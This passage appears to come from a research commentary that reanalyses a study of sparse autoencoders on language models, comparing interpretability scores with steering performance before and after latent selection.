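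Wang and colleagues ranked SAEs by interpretability score and by how well they worked for steering, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings order every pair of SAEs the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them. Over all 90 SAEs it was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

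They then selected latents that had a large effect on the model's output. They amplified each latent and measured the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises p from 50% to 80%, −ln p falls from 0.69 to 0.22. They ranked latents by the size of the change, tested several groups and kept the best group for each SAE.

Selection roughly doubled the average steering score, or did slightly better. It rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Some of the increase may come from keeping the best of several results. The relationship with interpretability almost disappeared:

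| L0 | Kendall's coefficient, before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

After selection, the confidence interval for all 90 SAEs runs from −0.06 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with no relationship. In the rows for a single L0, only the first value, 0.54, is statistically significant.

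Those rows are the study's closest thing to a matched comparison, because they compare designs at similar sparsity. In SAEBench, most designs reconstructed about equally well at L0 values from 100 to 500, so the rows for 160 and 320 are probably close to matched on reconstruction too. The coefficient there is only 0.18 before selection. But each row has just 15 SAEs from three language models, so differences between the models also affect the result.

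Noise probably explains some of the weak correlation, since errors in either score pull the coefficient towards zero. The steering scores come from 100 latents per SAE, with five instructions used to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result. The correlation would probably be weak even with perfect measurements, because interpretability scores mostly test the encoder, whereas steering uses only the decoder direction. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a latent for reputation that was easy to understand only from its effect on the output.

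Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best. Their analysis doesn't establish this, because it compares the steering score of the selected latents with the interpretability score of the whole SAE. The selected latents could be easier or harder to describe than the rest. To find out, researchers would have to score their interpretability separately.

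For steering a model, choosing the right latents seems to matter more than choosing the SAE design. Before latent selection, the best design's average steering score was at most about 1.5 times the worst design's on the same model. Selecting latents raised the average score by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5.
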